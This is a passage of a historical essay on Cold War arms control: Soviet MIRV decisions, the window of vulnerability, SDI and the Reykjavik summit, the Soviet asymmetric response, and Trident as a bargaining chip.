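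The size and pace of the Soviet buildup are the weakest evidence that it was a reaction to American MIRVs. The Soviet warhead target stayed the same through the 1970s, while American MIRVs entered service in large numbers. Podvig found that the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on deployment. In 1979, 580 of the 1,398 Soviet silos could still withstand no more than 150 psi. The 1979 agreement may have imposed another limit by banning the addition of warheads to existing missiles. Soviet designers had earlier considered versions of the SS-18 with 38 warheads and the SS-19 with 18, though Podvig suspects they would have dropped these as impractical anyway.

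The steady target doesn't rule out American influence on the Soviet force. Soviet leaders set it when American MIRVs were already flying, so it can't show what they would have built otherwise, and there is no earlier Soviet plan for MIRVs to compare it with.

Podvig concludes that the Soviet leadership approved the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 largely to keep the design bureaus happy and to save money on silos. The SS-17 and SS-18, from Mikhail Yangel's bureau, could go into modified versions of existing silos, while the SS-19 needed a new silo. The SS-19 came from Vladimir Chelomey, who had designed the SS-11 and argued for keeping the old force. Once he changed sides, his bureau had a new missile to build. The bureaus' influence helps explain why the Soviet Union built three overlapping types when fewer would have done, but it does not explain why the country adopted MIRVs, because every bureau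 would have had work on single-warhead missiles too.

The wish to survive an attack explains that better, but it wasn't a purely domestic motive, since Soviet planners wanted to survive an American attack. Their silos were vulnerable before the United States had MIRVs, and MIRVs made the problem worse. Potter points out that in 1969 about three-quarters of Soviet strategic strength was in land-based missiles and less than 15 percent was on submarines, so the Soviet Union had more to fear from MIRVs than the United States did. American MIRVs probably made the Soviet programme more urgent and showed that the idea worked, but Soviet leaders had reasons to want MIRVs anyway, and the size of the force seems to have depended mainly on their own plans and budgets.

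### Could the two governments have banned MIRVs?

Briefing reporters in Vladivostok on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told senators that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

Krepon believes Kissinger had thought through the consequences of MIRVs. On 13 July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Arms Control Wonk concludes that everyone who mattered in the decision knew the consequences and preferred them to going without MIRVs.

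In 1973 and 1974 Kissinger tried to negotiate limits on Soviet MIRVs. In May 1973 he asked Brezhnev to accept a ban on testing land-based Soviet MIRVs while the 1972 agreement lasted, which would have let the United States keep the ones it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused, and Soviet MIRV tests began that summer. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered the Soviet Union more launchers in return for a larger American share of MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. That November, in Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each country could have 1,320 MIRVed launchers, which allowed both to keep building them.

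MIRVs were most valuable as a bargaining chip in 1969, when the United States had begun testing them and the Soviet Union had not. A joint halt would have required the United States to give up a weapon it had not yet fielded, and would have kept the Soviet Union from building MIRVs that later frightened Americans. By 1973 the Soviet Union was close to having MIRVs, so it cared less about limiting American ones than about finishing its own.

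There are good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1969. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and thought it had harmed American security. Yet he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a tight limit on anti-ballistic missiles, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. Podvig's findings give further reason for doubt. In July 1969 the Soviet leadership had just ended a bitter dispute by choosing a force for retaliation, and multiple warheads were part of that plan. A ban would have reopened the dispute and ended the design bureaus' new projects.

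On the other hand, a ban would also have removed the American MIRVs that threatened Soviet silos, so Soviet leaders would have had less need for their own. Whether that would have been enough is unknown, because Nixon never let Smith make the offer. In July 1971 Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, asked about a complete ban on ABMs. Smith wanted to propose one at once, but Nixon refused again. Kieninger thinks this was perhaps the last chance for a wider agreement that also covered MIRVs.

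Herbert York went further than Hyland. He argued in 1972 that several separate lines of research had led to MIRVs, including a rocket stage built to release several satellites, and that if officials had blocked one line, engineers would have reached MIRVs through another. Leitenberg replied that York had conflated developing a weapon with deciding to deploy it. Governments decide whether to deploy weapons, and the American government usually does so in public. York may be right that nobody could have stopped the research, but a ban on flight tests could have prevented deployment anyway, because neither country was likely to rely on a weapon it had never flown.

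### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and many Americans feared for their own missiles. According to a common calculation, the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of America's ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs. Those 210 missiles, with ten warheads each, would carry almost enough warheads to send two at each of the 1,054 American silos, and nearly 1,200 Soviet missiles would remain.

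The United States would still have had its submarines and bombers. A 1980 intelligence estimate found that those two forces could each destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value. Critics of SALT replied that a president in that position might not dare to use them. They thought ICBMs were the only American weapons that could hit Soviet silos. Without them, the president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back. The president might give in, or Soviet leaders might become bolder because they expected him to. The United States could not field more survivable missiles until the mid-to-late 1980s, and the years until then were the "window of vulnerability".

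Much of this depended on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit a silo. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of doing so is:

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose that R is 300 metres and that every warhead works. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86 percent chance. The chance for two warheads falls to 54 percent with a CEP of 400 metres and 22 percent with a CEP of 700 metres. An error of a few hundred metres in an intelligence estimate can therefore make a serious threat look weak, or the reverse.

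American intelligence made errors of that size. In 1974 it estimated the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at 470 metres. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review its evidence, and the panel argued that the missiles were more accurate than that. Later estimates were about 400 metres. The Soviet documents that Podvig examined give 650 to 700 metres. The Soviet Union deployed improved versions from 1979. American analysts estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet tests showed about 350 to 430.

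Podvig also calculated what share of American silos a Soviet attack could have destroyed, assuming two warheads per silo and missiles that worked 85 percent of the time. In 1981 American intelligence had put the share at 75 to 80 percent, rising to about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American analysts had attributed to it ten years earlier. When he used their accuracy and yield figures in his model, he got their results, so they disagree about the missile data and not the method. His accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because he converted them from the maximum error that Soviet engineers recorded, and because the test flights covered only about 6,300 kilometres, against the 8,000 to 9,000 that a real attack would require. Longer flights would probably have made the missiles less accurate, which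 would strengthen his case.

American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. Their published estimates of the pressure the silos could withstand ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 psi. The strongest silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and in 1979 only 334, about a quarter of the total, were that strong. The CIA expected about 650 Soviet ICBMs to survive an American first strike, while Podvig puts the number at about 300. The comparison that had alarmed so many Americans, of the forces each side would have left after an attack, was therefore wrong about both sides.

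Capabilities alone don't settle what Soviet leaders wanted, since a government can want a first-strike force and fail to build one. Leitenberg, relying on American data, thought it "unquestionable" that Soviet ICBM policy emphasised the ability to destroy hardened targets, because the Soviet Union improved the accuracy of its missiles so quickly. He reasoned that work on the improvements must have begun long before the first MIRVs entered service. According to Podvig's documents, it began in 1976, two years after they entered service. The documents also indicate that the Soviet Union put most of its effort elsewhere. It designed missiles to launch within three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos, tested their electronics against radiation in underground nuclear explosions, and spent heavily on mobile missiles and on communications that could survive an attack. In 1980 it shelved a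 guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Podvig takes that as a sign that destroying silos was not a priority, although the work resumed in 1984.

According to Podvig, the fear opened the way in the United States for the MX missile and Trident II, an accurate submarine missile, and eventually for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviet MIRVs that the American programme had helped bring about became a reason for new American weapons. Mistaken estimates made the Soviet force look more dangerous than it was, but they did not cause all the alarm. Soviet ICBMs were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, and Schlesinger worried less about a surprise attack than about Soviet leaders taking risks because they thought they were ahead.

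In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It nevertheless recommended building 100 MX missiles and putting them in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main argument for a new missile. Leitenberg thought the commission did this partly to spare the Reagan administration embarrassment. The same year, the Soviet Union began developing two ICBMs accurate to about 220 metres, roughly the accuracy American analysts had believed Soviet missiles already had. It began deploying them in 1987–88.

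## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative bring Soviet concessions or Soviet weapons?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grew out of a speech on 23 March 1983, in which Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration then started a research programme, which critics called Star Wars, on shooting down Soviet missiles. According to Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, a government study that summer proposed five years of research costing $25 billion before the country decided whether to build anything. Yonas led the study's panel on beam weapons and became SDI's first chief scientist.

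The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight. The engines are still burning, so the missile is easy to see, and all its warheads are still on board. By the 1980s most Soviet SS-18s carried ten warheads, so a single hit could stop all ten. Weapons on American soil could not reach a missile rising over Siberia, so the defence needed weapons in orbit. Researchers studied lasers, particle beams and small interceptors. Yonas recalls that every beam weapon they considered needed many advances in science and technology, and that by 1986 the programme had few accomplishments, if any.

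The ABM Treaty was also an obstacle to SDI. It allowed research on defences in space but, as both governments had usually read it, not tests there. Reagan's administration began to argue for a looser reading. Much of the bargaining of 1986 was about where research ended and testing began.

### A bargaining chip that Reagan would not trade

Reagan told his advisers in 1986 that the United States could not "under any circumstances" make SDI a bargaining chip, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He wanted a defence that both countries would eventually share. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and Gorbachev complained at their second summit that he had heard the comparison ten times.

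Other Americans wanted to trade SDI for Soviet concessions. Schlesinger, by then out of office, thought its best use was as a bargaining chip. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted a deal in which the United States gave up nothing. He advised Reagan to offer "the sleeves from our vest" on SDI and let Soviet leaders think they had got the overcoat. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in June 1986 Shultz argued the Soviet Union had "reopened the bazaar" on cuts in long-range missiles and was giving way on SDI research. He wanted to use the opening to protect SDI under later presidents.

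In July, Reagan wrote to Gorbachev and offered not to deploy a defence for seven years. This was close to Shultz's idea of trading away something the United States did not have, since nobody expected a working system by then. Soviet experts knew this too, as a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked any such trade. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he warned that bargaining over how much of SDI to give up would set the United States up "for a fall".

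Some of the people who ran SDI saw it as a bargaining chip, but the president did not. A Soviet official who read American newspapers could not be sure which side would win.

### The case that SDI forced concessions

Supporters argue that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a race in advanced technology, and that Soviet leaders made concessions because they knew they could not win it. The timing seems to support this argument. A year after walking out over the American missiles in Europe, Soviet negotiators agreed to return, although the missiles were still arriving, and they insisted that the new talks cover weapons in space. In October 1986 Gorbachev offered far deeper cuts than his predecessors had. John Lewis Gaddis, a leading historian of the Cold War, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, called it "the greatest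 sting operation in history".

Gorbachev's words are better evidence than McFarlane's. Before meeting Reagan in 1986, he said his main goal was to prevent a new stage of the arms race. He said the Soviet Union would lose such a race because it was already at the limit of what it could do. His briefing papers estimated that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defence. They advised him to delay the American programme to gain time for similar Soviet work.

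Yonas, who quotes all of this, still doubts that SDI brought down the Soviet Union. Because the program had achieved so little, he compares the idea to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. But a threat does not have to work to frighten someone, and the briefing papers suggest that Gorbachev's advisers greatly exaggerated this one. They told him, for example, that the Americans wanted a defence that would let through no more than one missile in a thousand.

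### What Kataev's papers add

Podvig checked the advocates' account against Kataev's papers and found very little sign that Soviet officials were thinking about SDI when they decided to return to the talks. Kataev's notes cover the agenda of about 20 meetings that the commission overseeing the defence industry held in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything that Podvig could connect to Reagan's plan. SDI did not formally exist until January 1984. Soviet estimates first considered it specifically in about 1985, after the two governments had agreed to resume talks.

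In Podvig's account, the Soviet demand to discuss space weapons came from an older belief that neither country could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build defences. At first the Soviet Union wanted a ban on space weapons before it would discuss missiles. After Washington agreed to put space on the agenda, Soviet officials accepted parallel talks on space weapons, long-range missiles and missiles in Europe. They returned with much the same positions on missiles that they had held in 1983. Podvig argues that if they had been desperate to stop SDI, they would have offered something in return.

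He also found no evidence that SDI strained the Soviet economy. The expensive projects in the Soviet response had begun before SDI, and most of the others never got past the design stage. Officials said little about moving money from weapons to civilian needs until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI.

These findings are compatible with Gorbachev's fear of losing a future arms race, because Podvig measured only past spending. Kataev's papers are also a better guide to that spending than to Gorbachev's fears. His work on the defence industry showed him which projects got approval, but he was not one of Gorbachev's close advisers on foreign policy. The case against SDI's influence is strong for the Soviet return to the talks and for the Soviet economy, but weaker for the deep cuts that Gorbachev offered in 1986.

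### A Soviet version of Star Wars

The Soviet Union first responded with a similar programme of its own. On 15 July 1985 its leaders approved research on a defence with several layers, on the ground and in space, so that the country would have the technology by 1995 if it decided to build one. The Ministry of Radio Industry ran one half, D-20, which covered ground-based defences. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which made rockets and spacecraft, ran the other, SK-1000, which covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons.

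Much of the package was existing work under a new name. The main project in D-20 was the A-135, a new defence for Moscow that the government had approved in 1978 along with a successor. SK-1000 included two anti-satellite weapons in development since the 1970s, the laser spacecraft Skif and a set of orbiting interceptors called Kaskad. The newer projects were mostly smaller or further off. Sambo would apparently have fired metal rods at warheads just above a missile silo. Kamin was a plan for space mines, with no flight tests before 1992. Naryad-V would have launched interceptors on SS-19 missiles against satellites as high as 35,000 kilometres.

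The push for a Soviet response came mainly from the defence industry. M.I. Gerasev, a Soviet specialist on the United States, remembered "zealots" who welcomed SDI and hurried to propose projects, expecting money. Velikhov's sceptical report did not stop them, partly because it recommended more research on beam weapons. Some political and military leaders worried that new defences would upset the nuclear balance, but Podvig found that their worries played almost no part in the decision.

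The Soviet space-laser project Skif began in 1976, before SDI, but by 1984 engineers had built no hardware because they had no laser suitable for use in space. That August the ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft carrying a one-megawatt gas laser from an aircraft programme. The laser could not have attacked satellites, but using it would have let engineers launch something by the end of 1987. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI prompted the order. He thinks the likelier reason was that Energia, a large new rocket, was nearly ready to fly, although SDI probably made it easier to ask for money.

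The July 1985 decision did change Skif. The leadership wanted a flight as early as 1986, so the engineers settled for a mock-up, Skif-DM, which was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tons. They also moved forward the first launch of Energia, the rocket that would carry it. The new schedule was about a year faster, but they could meet it only by leaving out the laser Skif was meant to demonstrate. They then put back a radar, a weak laser for aiming, and targets for the spacecraft to release and track. They also planned to test an exhaust system that would keep a gas laser from pushing the spacecraft around when it fired.

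When Skif-DM was nearly ready in the autumn of 1986, Gorbachev was demanding that the United States keep its own space weapons in the laboratory. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled the experiments with targets and with the laser exhaust. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the Energia rocket flew well, but Skif-DM was pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines to enter orbit, and it fell into the Pacific. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

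Work on the A-135, Moscow's missile defence, also slowed. By 1987 Soviet estimates of how well it would perform were much less optimistic. The military had planned for it to intercept up to 35 Pershing IIs, the fast American missiles in Europe, which the coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles would remove. The A-135's interceptors were not fully deployed until 1992.

### What the Soviet Union offered at Reykjavik

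Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials expected little. According to the National Security Archive (2006), which published both sides' records, the best outcome foreseen in Shultz's briefing book was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev instead proposed to halve all long-range nuclear weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, and the United States would keep SDI in the laboratory.

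Reagan answered with a plan to abolish all ballistic missiles within ten years. By the last afternoon, both men said they would be happy to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. Reagan promised to wait ten years before deploying a defence and to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him. Reagan would not give up testing outside the laboratory. Gorbachev told him "it's laboratory or goodbye", and they left without an agreement.

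The two governments later disagreed about what the Soviet Union had wanted. Reagan wrote in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviet proposals focused on "killing" SDI. Soviet spokesmen replied that they had only asked for it to remain research for ten years, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. The Americans had nothing ready to deploy, so that condition might have made little difference to them. Yonas thinks the laboratories had plenty to do for ten years and that the meaning of "laboratory" was open to dispute.

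Gorbachev's insistence is just as puzzling. Soviet scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply, and in March 1986 he had wondered aloud whether "we shouldn't be so afraid" of it. One reason for him to hold out was that he was proposing deep cuts, and even a poor defence matters more as the other side's missiles become fewer. If 1,500 Soviet warheads survived an American attack, a defence able to stop 300 would stop a fifth of the retaliation, but if cuts left only 375 survivors, it would stop four-fifths. The notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* record him saying on 14 October that the Soviet Union had gone so far that it needed "complete guarantees" of its security.

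Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, gives another reason. Soviet officials feared that the United States would use SDI's weapons to attack targets on the ground, since a laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile might also set fire to a city with almost no warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the Americans were really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon". The same year, the American analysts Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn cities within minutes. In 1986 a panel of American physicists advised the State Department that such attacks were feasible but made little sense, because nuclear weapons would work better. Reagan told Gorbachev much the same at Reykjavik.

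This fear explains why the scientists' advice did not settle the matter, because decoys that get warheads past a defence can't protect Moscow from a laser. It is hard to tell how many Soviet leaders believed in the danger, since they also had good reasons to use it in propaganda. But Westwick found the danger mentioned in a 1983 draft report by Soviet scientists as well as in speeches, and Gorbachev was still raising it in May 1988.

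Gorbachev may also have been thinking of his own weapons builders. Yonas suspects that Gorbachev's greatest fear at Reykjavik was the coming launch of Skif-DM, and that he hoped an agreement on laboratories would let him stop it. This is guesswork, and Yonas weakens it by saying the launch came shortly after the summit, although it came seven months later. Podvig, working from better evidence, also concluded that Soviet leaders doubted they could resist the defence industry's pressure for a Soviet version of SDI.

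Finally, the Politburo had approved Gorbachev's negotiating points in advance, and an essay from the Hoover Institution concludes that he probably could not go beyond them.

### Cheaper ways to beat a defence

On 14 October, two days after the summit, the Politburo ordered the work that became the asymmetric response. It asked the military what forces the country should have if the two sides agreed on reductions, and asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence. Gorbachev suspected that the Americans wanted to pull the Soviet Union into competing with SDI. The leadership received the results in July 1987 and approved them soon afterwards.

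One programme, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), dealt mainly with missiles. Its engineers proposed ways to get past each part of an American defence:

| Countermeasure | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|
| Faster-burning engines | Shorten the boost phase, so weapons in orbit have less time to fire |
| Spinning the missile | Spreads a laser's heat around the whole body instead of one side |
| Heat-absorbing coating | Makes a laser work longer to do the same damage |
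| Several second stages | Turn one missile into many targets while it is still climbing |
| Decoys | Hide the real warheads among false ones in space |
| Manoeuvring and gliding warheads | Leave the predictable path that interceptors aim for |

The most ambitious idea was to give each missile several second stages, eight on an SS-18 and between five and ten on the newer SS-24. A hundred SS-18s would have become 800 targets before the warheads separated, and Soviet engineers thought the missiles would lose very little carrying capacity. Other plans would have protected missiles on the ground, for example by moving them among shelters, as the Carter administration had intended for the MX, or by strengthening SS-18 silos to withstand 4,500 psi, three times as much as the strongest Soviet silos of 1979.

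The second programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would have attacked American satellites. Ashton Carter, a critic of SDI who later became defense secretary, thought attacking sensors in space was probably the cheapest and most effective countermeasure. Kontseptsiya-R combined Kontakt, an improved version of the older ground-launched system, and a plan to let the Moscow interceptors hit satellites in low orbits. By Soviet estimates, it would have cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison exaggerates how cheap it was, because SK-1000 included Energia, the Soviet space shuttle and the Mir space station.

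The Soviet Union never put the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They were contingency plans in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. One Soviet memorandum covered four cases, including one in which both countries cut their forces by half and the United States then withdrew from every treaty. The Soviet Union was also already replacing its missiles, so any new measures would have had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s. Podvig thinks the plans still mattered because they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their missiles without first stopping SDI.

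### Why Moscow untied the package

At the Politburo meeting after Reykjavik, nobody wanted to give up linking the issues, and Gorbachev told his colleagues, "only the package". Yegor Ligachev, the second man in the party, admitted that he had first thought of making a separate deal on the missiles in Europe because they were a particular danger to the Soviet Union. He had decided against it because then "Europe would slip away", meaning that Moscow would lose its influence on European opinion.

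The Soviet position softened within weeks. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but still not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. At the end of February 1987 Gorbachev proposed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles with no conditions about SDI.

People often credit the change in Soviet policy to Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who helped invent the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, with Gorbachev in the audience, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to missile cuts. Westwick doubts that one man just back from seven years in exile could have changed the policy. American visitors, including Kissinger, also told Soviet officials that month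 that the linkage made progress impossible, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

The countermeasures probably helped too. The leadership approved Protivodeystviye only in August 1987, too late to explain a decision made in February. But one of Kataev's papers, dated 27 January 1987, already described many of the measures and the four cases. Soviet leaders therefore had a good idea of how they could beat SDI about a month before they stopped making a deal on the European missiles depend on it. The timing fits Podvig's explanation, although he cites no paper in which Gorbachev gives this as his reason.

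At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and told Reagan to go ahead and deploy SDI if he wished. "I think you're wasting money," he said. "I don't think it will work."

Podvig treats this as the point when the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue, but Westwick shows that it did so only for the missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until a foreign ministers' meeting in Wyoming in 1989. Even then, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the link without the approval of the agencies that usually settled such questions. By that time the United States had reduced its commitment to SDI and shifted from beam weapons to "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors that could not attack the ground.

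### Did SDI get in the way?

Podvig concludes that SDI impeded disarmament and did nothing to bring it about. His best evidence is Reykjavik, where the two leaders agreed on almost everything else but left without a deal because they could not agree on testing. However, SDI may have blocked a treaty that would have failed anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that abolishing ballistic missiles would mean large increases in conventional forces, and the American visitors of February 1987 told Soviet officials that Congress would never have ratified the agreement.

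Soviet behaviour after the summit is the strongest evidence against his view. Reagan refused to give way, and the Soviet Union moved towards him, first on testing and then on the package. The History News Network, summarising the Soviet records, describes these as significant changes made to accommodate American demands. Advocates of SDI could fairly say that firmness worked. But the Soviet Union dropped its demand for limits on SDI without getting anything in exchange. It might have done so because SDI frightened it into a deal, or because SDI no longer frightened it very much. Gorbachev's remarks in Washington suggest the second.

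It is also unclear whether Gorbachev offered cuts in order to stop SDI or because he wanted them anyway. The Politburo notes of 14 October support both readings. Gorbachev said that an agreement would have created better conditions for developing the economy, and called this "the main thing". Gromyko said the leadership had weighed its concessions like gold nuggets, and he thought it vital to keep them linked to limits on SDI. Gorbachev was reporting a failure to colleagues who included hard-liners, so some of the tough language in the notes was probably for their benefit.

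The Soviet proposal at Reykjavik was in form a trade of strategic forces for limits on SDI, whatever Gorbachev privately wanted, so Podvig goes too far when he says there is no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered one. But it is hard to credit SDI with the cuts that followed. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles after it stopped asking for limits on SDI, and it later accepted deep cuts in long-range missiles without requiring such limits. Economic trouble and Gorbachev's views explain those decisions at least as well. According to War on the Rocks, the agreements of December 1987 needed Reagan's ambition, Gorbachev's wish to reduce nuclear weapons, and the bureaucratic skill of Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control and had doubts about SDI.

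If SDI had any value as a bargaining chip, it was greatest at Reykjavik, where the Soviet Union offered to halve its long-range weapons in exchange for ten years of limits on SDI testing. Reagan turned that down. Four months later Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for removing missiles from Europe, and the opportunity to trade SDI had begun to disappear.

### From Albatros to Golden Dome

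Three of the Soviet projects reached flight tests by 1990, including the IS-MU, an improved ground-launched anti-satellite system. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to cancel it in order to strengthen the Soviet position in the talks. The defence industry replied that the country would need it to destroy American satellites "or to use as leverage at the negotiations". Soviet officials were now defending a counter-buildup as a bargaining chip of their own. The system was in service from April 1991 to 1993.

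The second was Naryad-V. Its engineers flew the interceptor once, in November 1990, and there was talk of deploying as many as a hundred. Naryad-V's upper stage later became a commercial space booster.

The third, Albatros, has lasted longest. It began in February 1987 as a new ICBM whose gliding warhead would fly most of the way inside the atmosphere to avoid detection and get past American defences. The design bureau behind it had built the SS-11 and SS-19 but was now the only missile bureau without an ICBM in development, so it had its own reasons to want the project. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the bureau kept the glide vehicle and tested it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, describing it as an answer to new American missile defences. The vehicle, now called Avangard, entered service in 2019.

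The missile half of Albatros gave way to a new single-warhead design, which two bureaus developed separately. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Moscow institute finished it as the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and fielded a mobile version in 2006. By then SDI, which had helped to justify the Soviet response, had been over for years. These weapons suggest that Soviet engineers were right to expect that they could offset a defence without copying it.

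In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new missile defence for the whole United States, which he later named Golden Dome. Like SDI, it calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles in the boost phase. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping said in a joint statement that May that it was deeply destabilising because it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. In September Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the offer. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

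So far the Russian reaction to Golden Dome consists mostly of weapons that Russia already had or was building. In October 2025 Putin announced a long test flight of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but he had unveiled that missile in 2018, along with Avangard, as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. He unveiled both weapons too early for them to be reactions to Golden Dome, though they may well be reactions to earlier American defences.

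China's case is harder to judge. Satellite photographs showed it building roughly 300 new missile silos in 2021, more than three years before Trump's order, and the Pentagon was already predicting that it would have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China goes well past that number, Golden Dome will be one possible reason. But the Pentagon's forecast could be wrong, as American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were in the 1960s, and Beijing has not published the building plans it had before 2025.

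## How were Trident, cruise missiles and other leverage weapons answered?

Reagan refused to trade SDI, but earlier administrations had spoken more openly of their weapons as bargaining chips. In the 1970s they asked Congress for several new systems, arguing partly that Soviet negotiators would not make concessions without them. They traded away most of the Safeguard missile defence but kept the Trident submarine and the long-range cruise missile. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had counterparts to both.

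### Safeguard

Safeguard is the standard example of a bargaining chip that worked, and it probably did earn a concession, though perhaps a small one. Kissinger's office thought that without the 1972 ABM Treaty the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive system. Moscow also accepted a freeze on offensive missiles, which it had resisted. Huisken (1980) reports in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* that in late 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted to limit ABMs alone, and would discuss offensive weapons only if the United States counted its nuclear-capable aircraft in and around Europe. Moscow was therefore asking for the ABM limit itself, which is the main reason to doubt that Safeguard earned anything. But Kosygin had refused such a limit in June 1967, before the United States had decided to build a defence, so the American programme may be what changed Soviet minds. Washington would then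 have obtained the freeze in return for the ABM limit, but how much Moscow gave up by accepting it is hard to judge. Kissinger's office projected that the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, against the 62 that the agreement allowed, but admitted that Moscow may not have planned any more ICBMs.

### Trident and Typhoon

The 1972 freeze limited the number of submarine missiles but let both countries replace old submarines with new types. Gerard Smith had warned in 1969, as quoted by Kieninger, that leaving weapons uncontrolled would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Trident, which the Navy first called the Undersea Long-range Missile System (ULMS), was one of the largest American programmes in those channels. Each submarine would carry 24 missiles with a range of about 4,000 nautical miles. According to Kissinger's office, the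 new missile would expand the area where American submarines could patrol from 4 million square miles of ocean to some 35 million.

The same office argued that Trident would give the United States leverage because the submarine would be ready at about the time the 1972 agreement ran out, giving Soviet leaders a reason to negotiate before then. The Pentagon took up the idea. According to the Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, Elliot Richardson, defense secretary for a few months in 1973, asked the Joint Chiefs whether Trident and the B-1, a new bomber, gave the United States enough leverage or whether it should propose another programme. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the administration wanted new weapons as "bargaining chips" and had requested $1.3 billion to keep speeding up Trident. But while Laird ran the Pentagon, he said in a television interview,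 quoted in the magazine article *Overkill Is Not Enough*, that he saw no reason to connect the submarine with SALT.

In private, Nixon and Kissinger agreed not to trade Trident. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a transcript of a White House tape from the months before the 1972 agreement, records Nixon saying "I don't want to give away that submarine thing" and Kissinger adding that any agreement had to preserve it. An instruction to the negotiators that year, published by the Office of the Historian, called for terms that would let the Navy start building Tridents without first destroying its Polaris submarines. In the spring of 1973 the State Department supported a complete freeze on MIRV deployment, under which the United States would have stopped Trident and the Soviet Union would have had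 no MIRVs at all. The Pentagon objected because it would lose Trident. Officials who called the submarine leverage had no plan to cancel it. They seem to have meant that the prospect of it would make Soviet leaders more accommodating about other weapons.

Moscow asked the United States several times to cancel Trident. In October 1973 Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on any "new generation" of submarine missile. The following March, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev told Kissinger in the Kremlin that "if you commission Trident, we will have to build new submarines too", and proposed that neither country do so. He also offered to stop work on a bomber he called the 160 if the United States stopped the B-1. Kissinger replied that the Americans were not familiar with the 160, and promised only to keep the B-1 out of service while the agreement lasted.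 He did not respond to the offer on submarines.

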